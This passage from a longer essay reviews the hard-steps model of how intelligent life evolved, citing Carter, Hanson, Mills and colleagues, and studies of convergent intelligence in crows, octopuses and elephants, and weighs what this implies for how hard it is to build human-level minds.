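- The expected time is how long intelligent observers would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable for ever. Nobody knows how to calculate it.
- The actual time is how long they took on Earth, a little under 5 billion years.
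- The available time is how long the Earth stays habitable. Carter took this to be the period in which the Sun burns hydrogen, about 10 billion years.

Evolution took about half the available time to produce us. Carter found this odd, because the processes that set the pace of evolution seem unrelated to those that set the lifetime of a star. He considered three explanations. If the expected time were much shorter than the available time, we would expect to have appeared when Earth was much younger. If the two were about equal, biology and astrophysics would match by coincidence, which he thought implausible in advance. If the expected time were much longer, most planets would never produce observers, but the few that did would have to do so before their time ran out, often well into it. Carter chose the last explanation.

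We can calculate how much of this conclusion comes from the date. Suppose evolution needs a single random event. If the event takes 100 million years on average, the chance of still waiting for it after 4.5 billion years is e^−45, or about 3 in 10^20, so that explanation is almost certainly wrong. If it takes 10^1000 years on average, then on the rare planets where it happens in time, it is equally likely to happen at any point in the 10 billion years, and 4.5 billion is unremarkable. If it takes 4.5 billion years on average, our date is almost as unremarkable, and the likelihood ratio between these last two cases is only about 1.1 to 1.

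The date therefore rules out fast evolution but does not distinguish moderately slow evolution from extremely slow evolution. Carter favors extremely slow evolution because of the prior. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, if we have no idea what the expected time is, we should spread our belief over an enormous range of values, and very little of that range is near 10 billion years. Biological evidence that the expected time was at most 100 billion years would remove most of the reason for thinking that minds are extremely rare.

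The argument also depends on SSA. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives a hypothesis more weight for every extra planet with observers like us, which makes its weight proportional to λe^(−λt), where t is the actual time and λ is one divided by the expected time. This weight is greatest when the expected time equals the actual time, so someone who accepts SIA has reason to choose the explanation that Carter dismissed as a coincidence. The calculations below use SSA unless otherwise stated.

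### Picking locks against the clock

Intelligence presumably required a sequence of many changes. A step in that sequence is hard if its expected waiting time, once the earlier steps are complete, is longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) uses an example about locks to show why the longest delays in the fossil record don't identify the hardest steps.

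Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The first lock has one dial with ten numbers, and each later lock has one more dial, so each takes ten times as long as the one before. Only about one person in 10,000 finishes within the hour, and we hear only about those who do.

| Lock | Average time with no deadline (hours) | Average time among people who finish (hours) |
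|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |

In the successful runs, the easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest take the same time as each other, although one is ten times harder, because anybody who spent longer on them ran out of time and dropped out of the sample. A lock with an expected time of a million years would also take about a quarter of an hour. We can therefore recognise an easy lock from its short time, but we can't rank the hard ones by difficulty.

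The average time left at the end is also 0.24 hours. This is useful for studying evolution because the time left is a clue to the number of hard steps, and astronomers and climate scientists can estimate how much longer the Earth will be habitable.

### Counting the steps

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, set out the mathematics. Let a hard step have a constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. Because λ is small, the chance that it happens by time t is about λt. If n such steps have to happen in order, the chance of finishing all of them by time t is about

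λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

This grows as tⁿ, so with five steps a planet that lasts twice as long is 32 times more likely to succeed. To find when the successful planets finish, divide by the same expression for the whole habitable lifetime, T. Everything cancels except

(t / T)ⁿ.

The values of λ have disappeared, which is the lesson of the locks in general form. The expected time of step m, among planets that complete all n steps, is

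m × T / (n + 1).

In effect, the n steps are scattered at random across the planet's history and divide it into n + 1 intervals with the same average length.

If our own appearance is the last step, we can set m equal to n, and n is then the time elapsed divided by the time left. Carter originally used a lifetime of 10 billion years, which gives 4.5 divided by 5.5, or about one hard step. Later climate studies found that the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun runs out of hydrogen. With a lifetime of 5.5 billion years, n is 4.5 divided by 1, or four to five steps. In 2007, Carter accepted a shorter lifetime of about 6 billion years and raised his estimate from one or two steps to five or six.

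The same model puts a rough upper limit on the number of hard steps. If the Earth has 1.1 billion years left, we have used about 80% of its habitable lifetime. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would finish at least this early, which is hardly evidence against seven. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is 2 in 10 billion. So our ancestors very probably did not need hundreds of improbable steps, and ordinary evolution must have been enough between a handful of hard ones.

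Shulman and Bostrom consider the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps, the last of them our own appearance, the chance that any of the other four also fell in that period is about 0.5%. This matters to someone who wants to build a mind because it limits how much luck could have been involved in making human brains different from those of other apes.

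Carter suggested two candidates for hard steps in 1983. Three years later the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten, and proposed that a hard step must have happened only once, must involve many genes and must be essential for intelligence. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compared eight published lists and picked out the five most popular candidates:

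1. the origin of life
2. photosynthesis that releases oxygen
3. complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes)
4. animals with many cells
5. *Homo sapiens*

The average gap between these is 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This even spacing is weaker evidence for the model than it looks, though supporters count it in the model's favour. If five steps fell at random, the gaps between them would typically vary by about 85% of their average length, whereas these vary by less than half. People also choose the candidates partly for their spacing. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, includes being well spread through Earth's history among the criteria for a hard step, so a list chosen this way cannot confirm that hard steps are well spread.

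### Why a small number of steps does not make success likely

Intelligence could be very hard to evolve even if only a few steps were hard. The chance per planet, q, is λ₁ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!, and we cannot recover the values of λ from the dates. Suppose there are five hard steps, each with an expected wait ten times the habitable lifetime. Then q is (1/10)^5 divided by 120, or about 1 in 12 million. If one of the five steps were 10^990 times harder, q would fall by the same factor, but on the planets that succeed, every step would still happen at the same average time.

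If there were five hard steps, q is below 1%, but we can't say how far below. A single hard step is compatible with Hard Intelligence, the view that only 1 in 10^1000 living planets produces minds.

Some improbable steps in evolution would leave no trace in its timing. *Life Without Hard Steps?* (Hanson 2025) defines a "try-once" step as one where a system falls into some state and stays there forever, with only a certain chance that the state is the right one. Shulman and Bostrom describe how this could happen to brains. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but the first design to appear takes over every niche, and very few designs can ever develop into a human-level mind. Most planets would then be stuck with the wrong design, while on the lucky ones the dates would make every step look easy. Engineers could get stuck in a similar way, though they are better than evolution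 at abandoning an approach and starting again.

Disasters also complicate the count, because the standard model assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out the only lineage that has taken it. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the model to include catastrophes that undo steps. Successful planets would then tend to get through fragile steps faster, since a long pause leaves more time for a catastrophe to undo earlier progress. Carter's formula would therefore underestimate the number of steps. Shulman and Bostrom expect the error to be modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because longer periods also allow more chances to succeed.

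For engineers, it matters more which steps were hard than how many there were. They can ignore photosynthesis and complex cells, however improbable these were, but not so easily the last step, the evolution of *Homo sapiens*, which is on all eight lists that Mills and colleagues compared. Watson includes it because there seems to be no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. But we would also expect a delay of 500 million years on one planet if such species take that long to evolve on average, and a step that quick is not hard by Carter's definition.

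### Was the Earth simply not ready?

Carter rejected the possibility that minds evolve quickly because he found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival would have been greatly delayed. Mills and colleagues, who include geologists as well as astronomers, reply that Earth scientists can think of several reasons, and their main example is oxygen.

The air contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of Earth's history. The level rose during the Great Oxidation Event, which was complete by about 2.2 billion years ago, and settled near its present value only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need about 88%. So the Earth has been fit for humans for only about the last 9% of its history. Complex cells need far less oxygen, but they probably could not have evolved before the Great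 Oxidation Event either. Oxygen is a weaker explanation for when animals appeared, because by some estimates there was enough for them hundreds of millions of years before their first known fossils.

On this view, each major change happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it, and we are late because our window opened late. Mills and colleagues still have to explain why the candidate steps seem to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign of improbability. They offer three other explanations:

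- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without trace. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that when a trait has evolved repeatedly, 50 to 75% of the lineages that have it and left fossils contain five species or fewer, and such small groups easily disappear.
- The first lineage to take the step may have occupied the available niches and kept out later arrivals.
- The first lineage may have destroyed the conditions that made the step possible. Life probably began in air without oxygen, for instance, and photosynthesis then put an end to such air.

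An amoeba called *Paulinella* illustrates the first explanation. Biologists long believed that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into permanent structures for photosynthesis, in the ancestor of algae and plants. *Paulinella* did something very similar with different bacteria about 100 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know it had existed.

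These explanations show that a single origin need not have been improbable, but not that any particular step was probable. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. They argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen was bound to accumulate eventually, but admit that if it was not, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Carter had considered the point about oxygen in 2007 and replied that because living things produced the oxygen, its rise may itself have been a hard step or the result of one.

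Watson accepts that the Earth imposed long delays but keeps some hard steps. Photosynthesis began perhaps half a billion years before the Great Oxidation, and at least another billion years passed between the first complex cells and the upheavals that preceded large animals. Watson adds to the model periods after a step in which the next one cannot happen. If these add up to D, the expected time of the last step becomes

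(n × T + D) / (n + 1).

This applies the old formula to a shorter period, T − D, and then adds the delay D back on. If the lifetime T is 5.7 billion years and humans appeared 80% of the way through, Watson finds that a delay of 1.5 billion years lowers the best fit from four hard steps to between two and three. In Watson's preferred scenario, photosynthesis and complex cells are the earlier steps and humans are the last.

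Solving for n means subtracting the delay from the time elapsed and dividing the result by the time left. The next table uses this formula to compare the positions. In the last column, all the time before oxygen rose 400 million years ago counts as delay, as Mills and colleagues' account suggests. They put the time left at between 0.5 and 1.5 billion years, though some of the models they cite allow 1.9 billion.

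| Habitable time left (billion years) | Steps with no delay | Steps with 1.5 billion years of delay | Steps with 4.1 billion years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (Carter in 1983) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

The number of hard steps can be anything from none to nine, depending on two quantities that geologists and climate scientists have not determined precisely. Even the last column doesn't exclude a hard step. If the window for humans opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, we arrived 29% of the way through it. With exactly one hard step in that window, 29% of the planets that produce observers would do so at least as early, however improbable that step was.

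In reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson grants that the environment might have delayed any single step. But he thinks that without hard steps, it is a remarkable coincidence that the gaps between the great changes are about as long as the time the Earth has left. This objection is stronger than the one from even spacing alone, because nobody chose the time left to fit the model. Still, the numbers are few and uncertain, and they match only to within a factor of about two.

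### Codes and languages

Carter first guessed that the hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and the final breakthrough in the development of the brain. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) return to a similar pair in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language, and try to explain what made them hard.

In both cases, they argue, a code was useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depended on the code. Genes specify proteins, for example, but cells can read genes only with molecular machinery that the genes themselves specify. The organism that results then preserves and copies the code. Evolution had to find a code and an interpreter that worked together, because improving only one would not have helped much.

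Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that such pairs lie at saddle points. An evolving system near one is like a ball rolling along a mountain ridge towards a pass, where a small push to either side sends it down into a valley. Most systems would miss the narrow path and settle into something stable that never develops further. The researchers offer a reason why the steps might be hard but don't estimate how improbable they were, and their conjecture fits the dates only loosely. If there were two hard steps, the first should come a third of the way through the habitable period on average, whereas life appeared within about the first 15%. But the first step would come at least this early on about 27% of planets that complete both steps in time, so the early date isn't a serious objection.

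If language was the hard step, the evolutionary argument is weaker than if the hard step was photosynthesis, because language is part of what makes human minds capable. But AI developers already have languages and a huge stock of text on which to train machines, so they don't have to get a language started among animals that have none.

### Did life begin early because it was easy?

Life seems to have appeared soon after the Earth could support it. It took between 200 and 800 million years, depending on when the oceans formed and the largest impacts stopped. In 2002 the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis treated this as strong evidence that life begins easily. Brewer and colleagues retrace the dispute that followed and show that the conclusion depends on the prior and on which facts one counts as evidence.

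In the simplest model, life has a constant chance λ of beginning per billion years on any habitable planet. On Earth it began after about 0.5 billion years. If we treated the Earth as a planet picked at random, the likelihood of this would be λe^(−0.5λ), which is greatest when λ is 2 and falls towards zero as λ does. But we could not have observed a planet where life had yet to begin. To correct for this, we divide by the chance that life begins before some deadline, L:

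λe^(−0.5λ) / (1 − e^(−λL)).

When λ is very small, this levels off at 1/L instead of falling to zero. If life is extremely unlikely to begin, on the few planets where it does, it is equally likely to begin at any time before the deadline, so an early start is only slightly lucky.

Researchers have used different deadlines for life to begin. In 2008 Brewer used the present, 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, because life had to begin before we could observe it. In 2020 the astronomer David Kipping used the end of the period in which life could begin, which may be as late as 10 billion years after the Earth formed. Brewer and colleagues show that the likelihoods based on these deadlines are compatible, because the first assumes that we already know the present date and the second also counts the date as evidence. Their method, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), adds the evidence that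 anyone exists, the probability of which depends on the number of habitable planets.

The table shows how strongly each version favours λ = 2 over much smaller values. It assumes a million habitable planets and, in the last two columns, a deadline of 10 billion years.

| Value of λ compared with 2 | SIA, or no correction | Deadline now | Deadline in the future | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 740 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 | 7.3 to 1 |
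| 10^-6 | 740,000 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 10^-9 | 740 million to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 740 to 1 |

Once we correct for the selection effect, the early start is weak evidence, and the prior largely determines the conclusion. Suppose we allow values of λ up to 10 and use the present as the deadline. Someone who finds every value between 0 and 10 equally plausible starts out 99% sure that λ is above 0.1, and the early start only raises this to 99.4%. Someone who instead gives equal weight to each factor of ten between 10^-9 and 10 starts at 20% and ends at about 34%. Brewer found that Lineweaver and Davis had unintentionally used a prior of the first kind, which accounted for most of their confidence. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner noticed the same problem in 2012.

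The evidence is weaker still if other hard steps had to follow the origin of life. Planets where life began late would seldom have had time to complete those steps, so observers should expect to find that life began early on their planet whether or not it begins easily. With a habitable lifetime of 5.5 billion years and four later hard steps, the early start is at most about 1.2 times as likely under any other value of λ as under an extremely small one.

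Life may also have had longer to begin than the Earth's record suggests. Carter took seriously a proposal by the physicist Paul Davies that life began on Mars, which may have been habitable earlier, and reached the Earth in meteorites. The origin of life could then have taken a substantial fraction of a billion years and would count as a sixth hard step. If life began easily on Earth, Carter would count five hard steps.

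### What other planets could show

The lack of visible civilisations elsewhere is another check on these theories. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) pointed out that the space near us seems dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to a civilisation that spreads across the stars. He divided the path into nine steps, from a suitable star system, through simple life, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms and tool-using animals, to our present technology and then expansion into space. He did not assume that a single step accounts for all of this improbability.

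We have already passed eight of the nine steps. If they were all easy, the last must be nearly impossible, and something stops almost every civilisation like ours from spreading. Hanson now estimates that expanding civilisations appear about once per million galaxies. He complains that Mills and colleagues don't explain what could make them so rare, if not hard steps in the past. Mills and colleagues think there is less to explain, because astronomers have searched only a tiny part of the sky for signals. That is a fair reply about the lack of signals, but it is less convincing about the lack of visitors, since even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, a hundredth of its age.

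Telescopes that can analyse the air of distant planets may help decide between the theories. Earth had life before it had much oxygen, and these telescopes might recognise a similar planet either before or after its oxygen rose.

| Theory | Planets with life but little oxygen | Planets with oxygen from life | Planets with technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills and colleagues: no hard steps | Common among younger planets | Common among older planets | Common among planets that are old enough |
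| Watson: two or three hard steps | Possibly common | Almost certainly none found | Very rare |
| Carter: five hard steps | Common but short-lived and hard to detect | Rare | Very rare |
| Carter: six hard steps | Rare | Rare | Very rare |
| Prokopenko and colleagues: genetic code and language | Rare | Rare | Very rare |

The last row is what we should expect if the genetic code is as hard to evolve as Prokopenko and colleagues suppose. It would be difficult to distinguish their theory from Carter's six steps with telescopes, because astronomers would find very little if either were true.

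Oxygen alone would not be conclusive, since some chemical reactions produce it without life. Watson recommends looking for methane as well, because the two gases destroy each other, so if both are present, something must keep replacing them. If there was once life on Mars and it began independently of ours, the origin of life could hardly be a hard step. But if it was related to ours and had travelled by meteorite, we would still know of only one origin.

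Finding that oxygen-rich planets are common would show that photosynthesis is not a hard step, and would make it more likely that q is high. But we would need signs of technology, not just oxygen, to learn directly how often animals go on to develop minds like ours.

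## Do abilities that evolved more than once show that intelligence is easy to produce?

We were bound to find that every step towards human minds happened at least once among our ancestors, however improbable those steps were. This selection effect doesn't explain convergent evolution, in which the same trait appears independently in separate lineages, as toolmaking did in crows and humans. If an ability that our ancestors needed also evolved in a distant lineage, the second appearance is evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

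### Why a second success counts

Shulman and Bostrom's echolocation example shows how strong evidence can be when it is free of the selection effect. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the chance of finding echolocation on our planet is 0.01 if 1% of planets with observers have it and 1 if all of them do, a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1. Someone who began undecided between the two should therefore become about 99% sure that echolocation is common.

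We can treat an ability that our ancestors did need in the same way, as long as we count only its appearances outside our ancestry. Suppose that animals as clever as crows evolve outside the observers' own ancestry either on half of the planets with observers or on one in a billion. Our own ancestors' success has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses, so it favours neither. The existence of crows favours the first hypothesis by 500 million to 1. A larger universe doesn't weaken this result, because the proportion of observers who share a planet with such animals stays the same.

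Both calculations are about planets that already have everything observers need. If echolocation requires a brain, finding bats on such a planet is no evidence about whether brains are hard to evolve.

Abilities that evolved more than once are also evidence about whole planets, not single lineages. If a planet has a million animal lineages and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming as clever as a crow, about ten will do so, even though nearly all lineages fail. Repeated success therefore supports the premise that evolution produces such animals without needing much luck. An engineer who can make only a few attempts would also want to know how many lineages failed.

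### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The next table lists the main examples, with the dates and abilities that Shulman and Bostrom gave in 2012.

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | What the animals can do |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Remember, communicate visually, use tools |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Make tools, pass on ways of using them, deceive rivals to protect hidden food |
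| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Use tools, judge numbers, show empathy, recognise themselves in a mirror |

The best-known individual is a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. According to a review that Shulman and Bostrom cite, elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes.

Octopuses have evolved separately from us for longer than elephants or chimpanzees have. Our last common ancestor with them was the very simple, tiny, wormlike animal that Moravec cited in 1976, yet octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do. Elephants are weaker evidence because our last common ancestor with them was an early mammal, which already had a mammal's brain. Chimpanzees hardly count as evidence because they share all but the last few million years of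 our evolutionary history.

### Did birds and mammals evolve the same circuit twice?

How much evidence crows add depends on what the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had. Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a layered sheet of cells in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Birds have no neocortex, and most of their pallium consists of clusters of cells, but both groups process sights and sounds with a similar circuit. One set of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. A second set combines the signals, and a third sends the results out of the pallium. Either the common ancestor had this circuit about 320 million years ago, or the circuit evolved more than once.

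*Science* published three studies of the question together in February 2025. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how the circuit develops in chicks, geckos and mice. They injected embryos with a chemical that marks dividing cells, to see which neurons formed on which day. In the main chick circuit, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, whereas in mice other neurons form earlier. The circuits also grow from different regions of the embryonic pallium. A single mouse stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the circuit, but a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places.

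The researchers concluded that the circuits probably evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), team member Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which work alike but develop very differently.

The other two studies looked at genes. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024), Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues measured which genes were active in 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and compared the results with data from mice and lizards. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues trained deep-learning models to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. According to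 VIB's *A new view on 300 million years of brain evolution* (2025), this method can reveal shared rules of gene control even where the DNA sequence has changed.

All three teams found much the same pattern. Inhibitory neurons, which reduce the activity of other neurons, are very similar in birds and mammals, but excitatory neurons, which carry signals onward, mostly differ. Outside the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the main exception is the mesopallium, a part of the bird pallium whose neurons resemble those in the deep layers of the neocortex.

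The teams disagree more about what such a resemblance means. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that a circuit inherited by two species should develop from the same region and in a similar order in both, so they regard similar cells with different origins as convergent. They admit that they can't exclude an inherited circuit whose development later changed, but they think this unlikely. Zaremba, however, thinks that mesopallial and deep-layer neurons probably do share an ancestor. Zaremba's team also found that neurons from two distant parts of the chick embryo become more alike late in development. This shows that cells can converge, but it also suggests that where a neuron forms is an imperfect guide to what it becomes. In Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025), Zaremba describes a mixture of conservation, divergence and convergence.

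Work on other animals also suggests a mixture of shared ancestry and independent evolution. In *Cell-type profiling in salamanders identifies innovations in vertebrate forebrain evolution*, Woych, Ortega Gurrola and colleagues treat the neocortex and the corresponding structure in birds and reptiles as independent innovations, but trace parts of the bird and reptile structure back to the ancestors of all four-limbed animals. The mesopallium is also involved in vision. In *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that part of the mesopallium in pigeons exchanges signals in both directions with a major visual area. So the neurons with the strongest evidence of a shared origin may contribute to the abilities that look convergent.

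Birds and mammals most likely inherited many of the same components and arranged them differently. This is moderately encouraging for engineers because it means complex behaviour doesn't require a layered cortex. The studies provide less evidence about cleverness itself, because they examined sensory circuits in chickens, mice and lizards. Crows presumably have much the same circuits as chickens, so something else must explain why crows are better at solving problems.

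### Luck that every lineage shares

If two lineages inherited the same lucky advantage, their separate successes do not show that the advantage was easy to evolve. Eyes, for example, evolved perhaps 40 times, as Mills and colleagues note, and the biologist Ernst Mayr inferred that evolving them is "not at all improbable". But all eyes use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and they share some of the genes that control their development, such as PAX6. The last common ancestor of animals with eyes already had both, so opsins could have been extraordinarily hard to evolve even if eyes then evolved 40 times.

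Such inheritances can last a very long time. In *Conservation of cis-regulatory codes over half a billion years of evolution*, Ogawa, Liu and colleagues compared the retinas of lampreys, fish, birds and mammals and found that the rules for switching genes on have survived in every major class of retinal cell.

Shulman and Bostrom worry about three kinds of shared luck:

- The Earth may be unusually favourable to intelligence because of its geology, its place in the Solar System or even the laws of physics.
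- Nervous systems, which they say evolved only once, may have been very hard to evolve.
- The wormlike ancestor may have had some obscure genetic or physiological feature that did nothing conspicuous at the time but later made clever brains possible.

The first is unlikely to matter for designing AI, because that doesn't depend on a planet avoiding asteroids. The second is more serious. Computer models predict the behaviour of single neurons well, but they might still leave out something subtle that matters. The third is the hardest to test, because we don't know what feature to look for. Every clever animal we know of descends from that ancestor, so comparing them can't show whether they all depend on the same piece of luck.

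### Abilities that may not extend to human level

A crow's brain may also be a poor starting point for a human-level mind. Shulman and Bostrom compare such a brain to chess programs, which outplay people but use methods that are hard to adapt to anything else. Animals behave more flexibly than chess programs, but two animals that behave alike may still think differently, and only one of their ways of thinking may be possible to build on. The less we expect octopus or crow intelligence to scale up, the less we can infer from its repeated evolution about human intelligence.

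Shulman concludes that the clever animals leave three possibilities open. Human-level minds may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. The step from animals like crows and chimpanzees to humans may be hard. Or the clever animals' common ancestor may, by luck, have had a type of brain unusually easy to extend. In that case, we should expect several of the ancestor's descendants to be clever, so the cleverness of octopuses and crows does not count against this third possibility.

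### Why is there no second human-level species?

Several lineages have become as clever as crows or apes, but only ours has reached human level. The last step may be very hard. Shulman and Bostrom offer another explanation, that the first species to take it prevents others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, which they say include those of all our closest relatives, and we are now firmly established as the dominant tool-users. If this is typical, most civilisations will have no intellectual equals even if human-level minds evolve easily.

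A rough calculation supports them. Suppose ten lineages are as clever as crows, and each would take another 10 million years on average to reach human level. The first to reach it then needs 100,000 years to take over the planet. The chance that none of the other nine reaches human level in that time is e^(−0.09), or 91%. If the last step is extremely hard, that chance is almost 100%. Our being the only species at human level therefore favours a hard last step by only about 1.1 to 1.

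This explanation might fail if most intelligent species could not handle objects well enough to develop technology and take over. But most of the clever animals we know of can use tools, except perhaps whales and dolphins.

We could learn more from a long delay before the first success. If ten lineages had already been at crow level for 34 million years, and the average wait per lineage were 10 million years, the chance that none had succeeded would be e^(−34), or about 2 in 10^15. We could then rule out that average. An average of 340 million years would fit the delay well, and ten such lineages would still produce a human-level species about once every 34 million years. So the last step could be very slow for any one lineage and still be likely on a planet with many of them. To apply this, we would need to know when animals first reached crow level, but fossils preserve only the size and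 shape of their brains.

### Did one extinction make all of them possible?

Some people think fossils show that birds, elephants and humans all owe their intelligence to a single accident. The extinction 66 million years ago, once known as the K–T event, killed all the dinosaurs except birds. *Was the K-T event a Great Filter?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses older charts of brain size relative to body size to argue that intelligence stagnated throughout the Mesozoic, the age of the dinosaurs, and rose only after the extinction. The extinction had to be severe enough to kill the large land animals but mild enough to spare the small burrowing mammals. If so, intelligence in birds and mammals depended on the same lucky event, which happened long after their last common ancestor lived.

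Even if such an extinction was necessary, it need not have been very unlikely. According to one reply to the post, comparable extinctions may happen about once every 500 million years. Animals will have had roughly 1.5 billion years on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so the chance of at least one in that time would be 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. If only one such extinction in ten has the right effects, the chance falls to 26%. Both figures are far higher than the odds of 1 in 10^1000 in Hard Intelligence.

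Recent fossil work also contradicts the claim that brains stagnated everywhere. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a 2025 paper on fossil brains, identifies three groups of warm-blooded animals whose brains became much larger relative to their bodies: the coelurosaurs (the dinosaurs that include birds), mammals and their close extinct relatives, and probably the flying pterosaurs. The pterosaurs and all the coelurosaurs except birds had died out by the end of the Mesozoic, so their brains must have grown before then. *Whence the birds* notes that researchers have linked birds' distinctive brains to their survival of the extinction that ended the Mesozoic. If that link is right, those brains also evolved before the extinction.

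The same fossils partly support the objection, since large brains were the exception. Ceratosaurs, another group of dinosaurs, were probably warm-blooded but still had small brains after about 150 million years. The brain of one late ceratosaur, *Majungasaurus*, probably resembled that of a living crocodile.

After the dinosaurs died out, mammals' bodies at first grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. Bertrand and colleagues (2022) report this in *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, based on scans of fossil skulls. According to SABC News, 28 of the specimens came from the first 10 million years after the extinction and 96 from the Eocene, the epoch that followed. Several lineages independently evolved large brains during the Eocene, which Bertrand and colleagues attribute to growing competition as ecosystems filled up.

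These results suggest that the extinction was at most one of several causes. It may still have mattered a lot by giving mammals the chance to become large and diverse. The lineages that shared this chance are not fully independent examples. If dinosaurs did hold mammals back, q is lower than it would otherwise be, but brains are no harder for engineers to design. The objection is also weak for octopuses, whose ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years before dinosaurs appeared. Octopuses have soft bodies that leave few fossils, so it is hard to tell when they became clever.

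### From nervous systems to crows

Convergent evolution is good evidence about the part of the path to human minds that runs from primitive nervous systems to brains like those of crows, elephants and octopuses. It provides almost no evidence about earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of neurons, because all these animals inherited the results of those steps from a common ancestor.

Suppose someone gives Hard Intelligence a 50% chance and splits that equally among three places where the great obstacle might lie: before nervous systems, between nervous systems and crow-level brains, and between those brains and ours. If the existence of the clever animals rules out the second place and is equally likely on every other hypothesis, the probability of Hard Intelligence falls from 50% to 40%. The probability that the obstacle lies somewhere after nervous systems, where it is most likely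 to matter to engineers, falls from 33% to 20%. The person in the earlier example, who gives engineers a 90% chance if minds are not hard to evolve and 30% if they are, would raise their overall estimate from 60% to 66%.

The remaining 20% concerns only the stretch between crow-level brains and ours. The timing of evolution makes it unlikely that this stretch contained many hard steps, but a single hard step could have been arbitrarily improbable. Other animals can't show whether there was such a step, because none has independently reached human-level intelligence.

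## Would it be a coincidence if human minds were near the upper limit?

No animal has a more capable mind than ours, so evolution provides no direct evidence that such a mind is feasible. Many people still think that humans are far below the limit. They argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first species able to build a civilisation also had the best mind that physics allows.

Nick Bostrom gives the best-known version. In a passage reproduced by organism.earth, he suggests thinking of humans as the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". We fill that niche because we got there first, not because we are well adapted to it. A blog post, Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018), sets out the reasoning in more detail:

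1. Evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brains of rat-like animals into those of chimps, and only about 5 million to get from there to human brains.
2. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, which is too recent for evolution to have changed our brains much since.
3. If less intelligent ancestors could have built a civilisation, they would have done so before we evolved. Our intelligence is therefore roughly the minimum that civilisation requires.
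4. That minimum is unlikely to also be the maximum that physics allows.

The second step holds up fairly well. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the standard formula for how long a useful mutation takes to spread through a population. The time is about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the number of people and s is the fraction by which the mutation increases its bearers' reproductive success. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 people, that is 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, so a mutation that useful would still be spreading today if it had first appeared when farming began.

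The third step is less rigorous. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and spent nearly all of that time without farms, so something besides intelligence must have helped determine when civilisation began. But 300,000 years is only about a twentieth of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimps, so civilisation did follow quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

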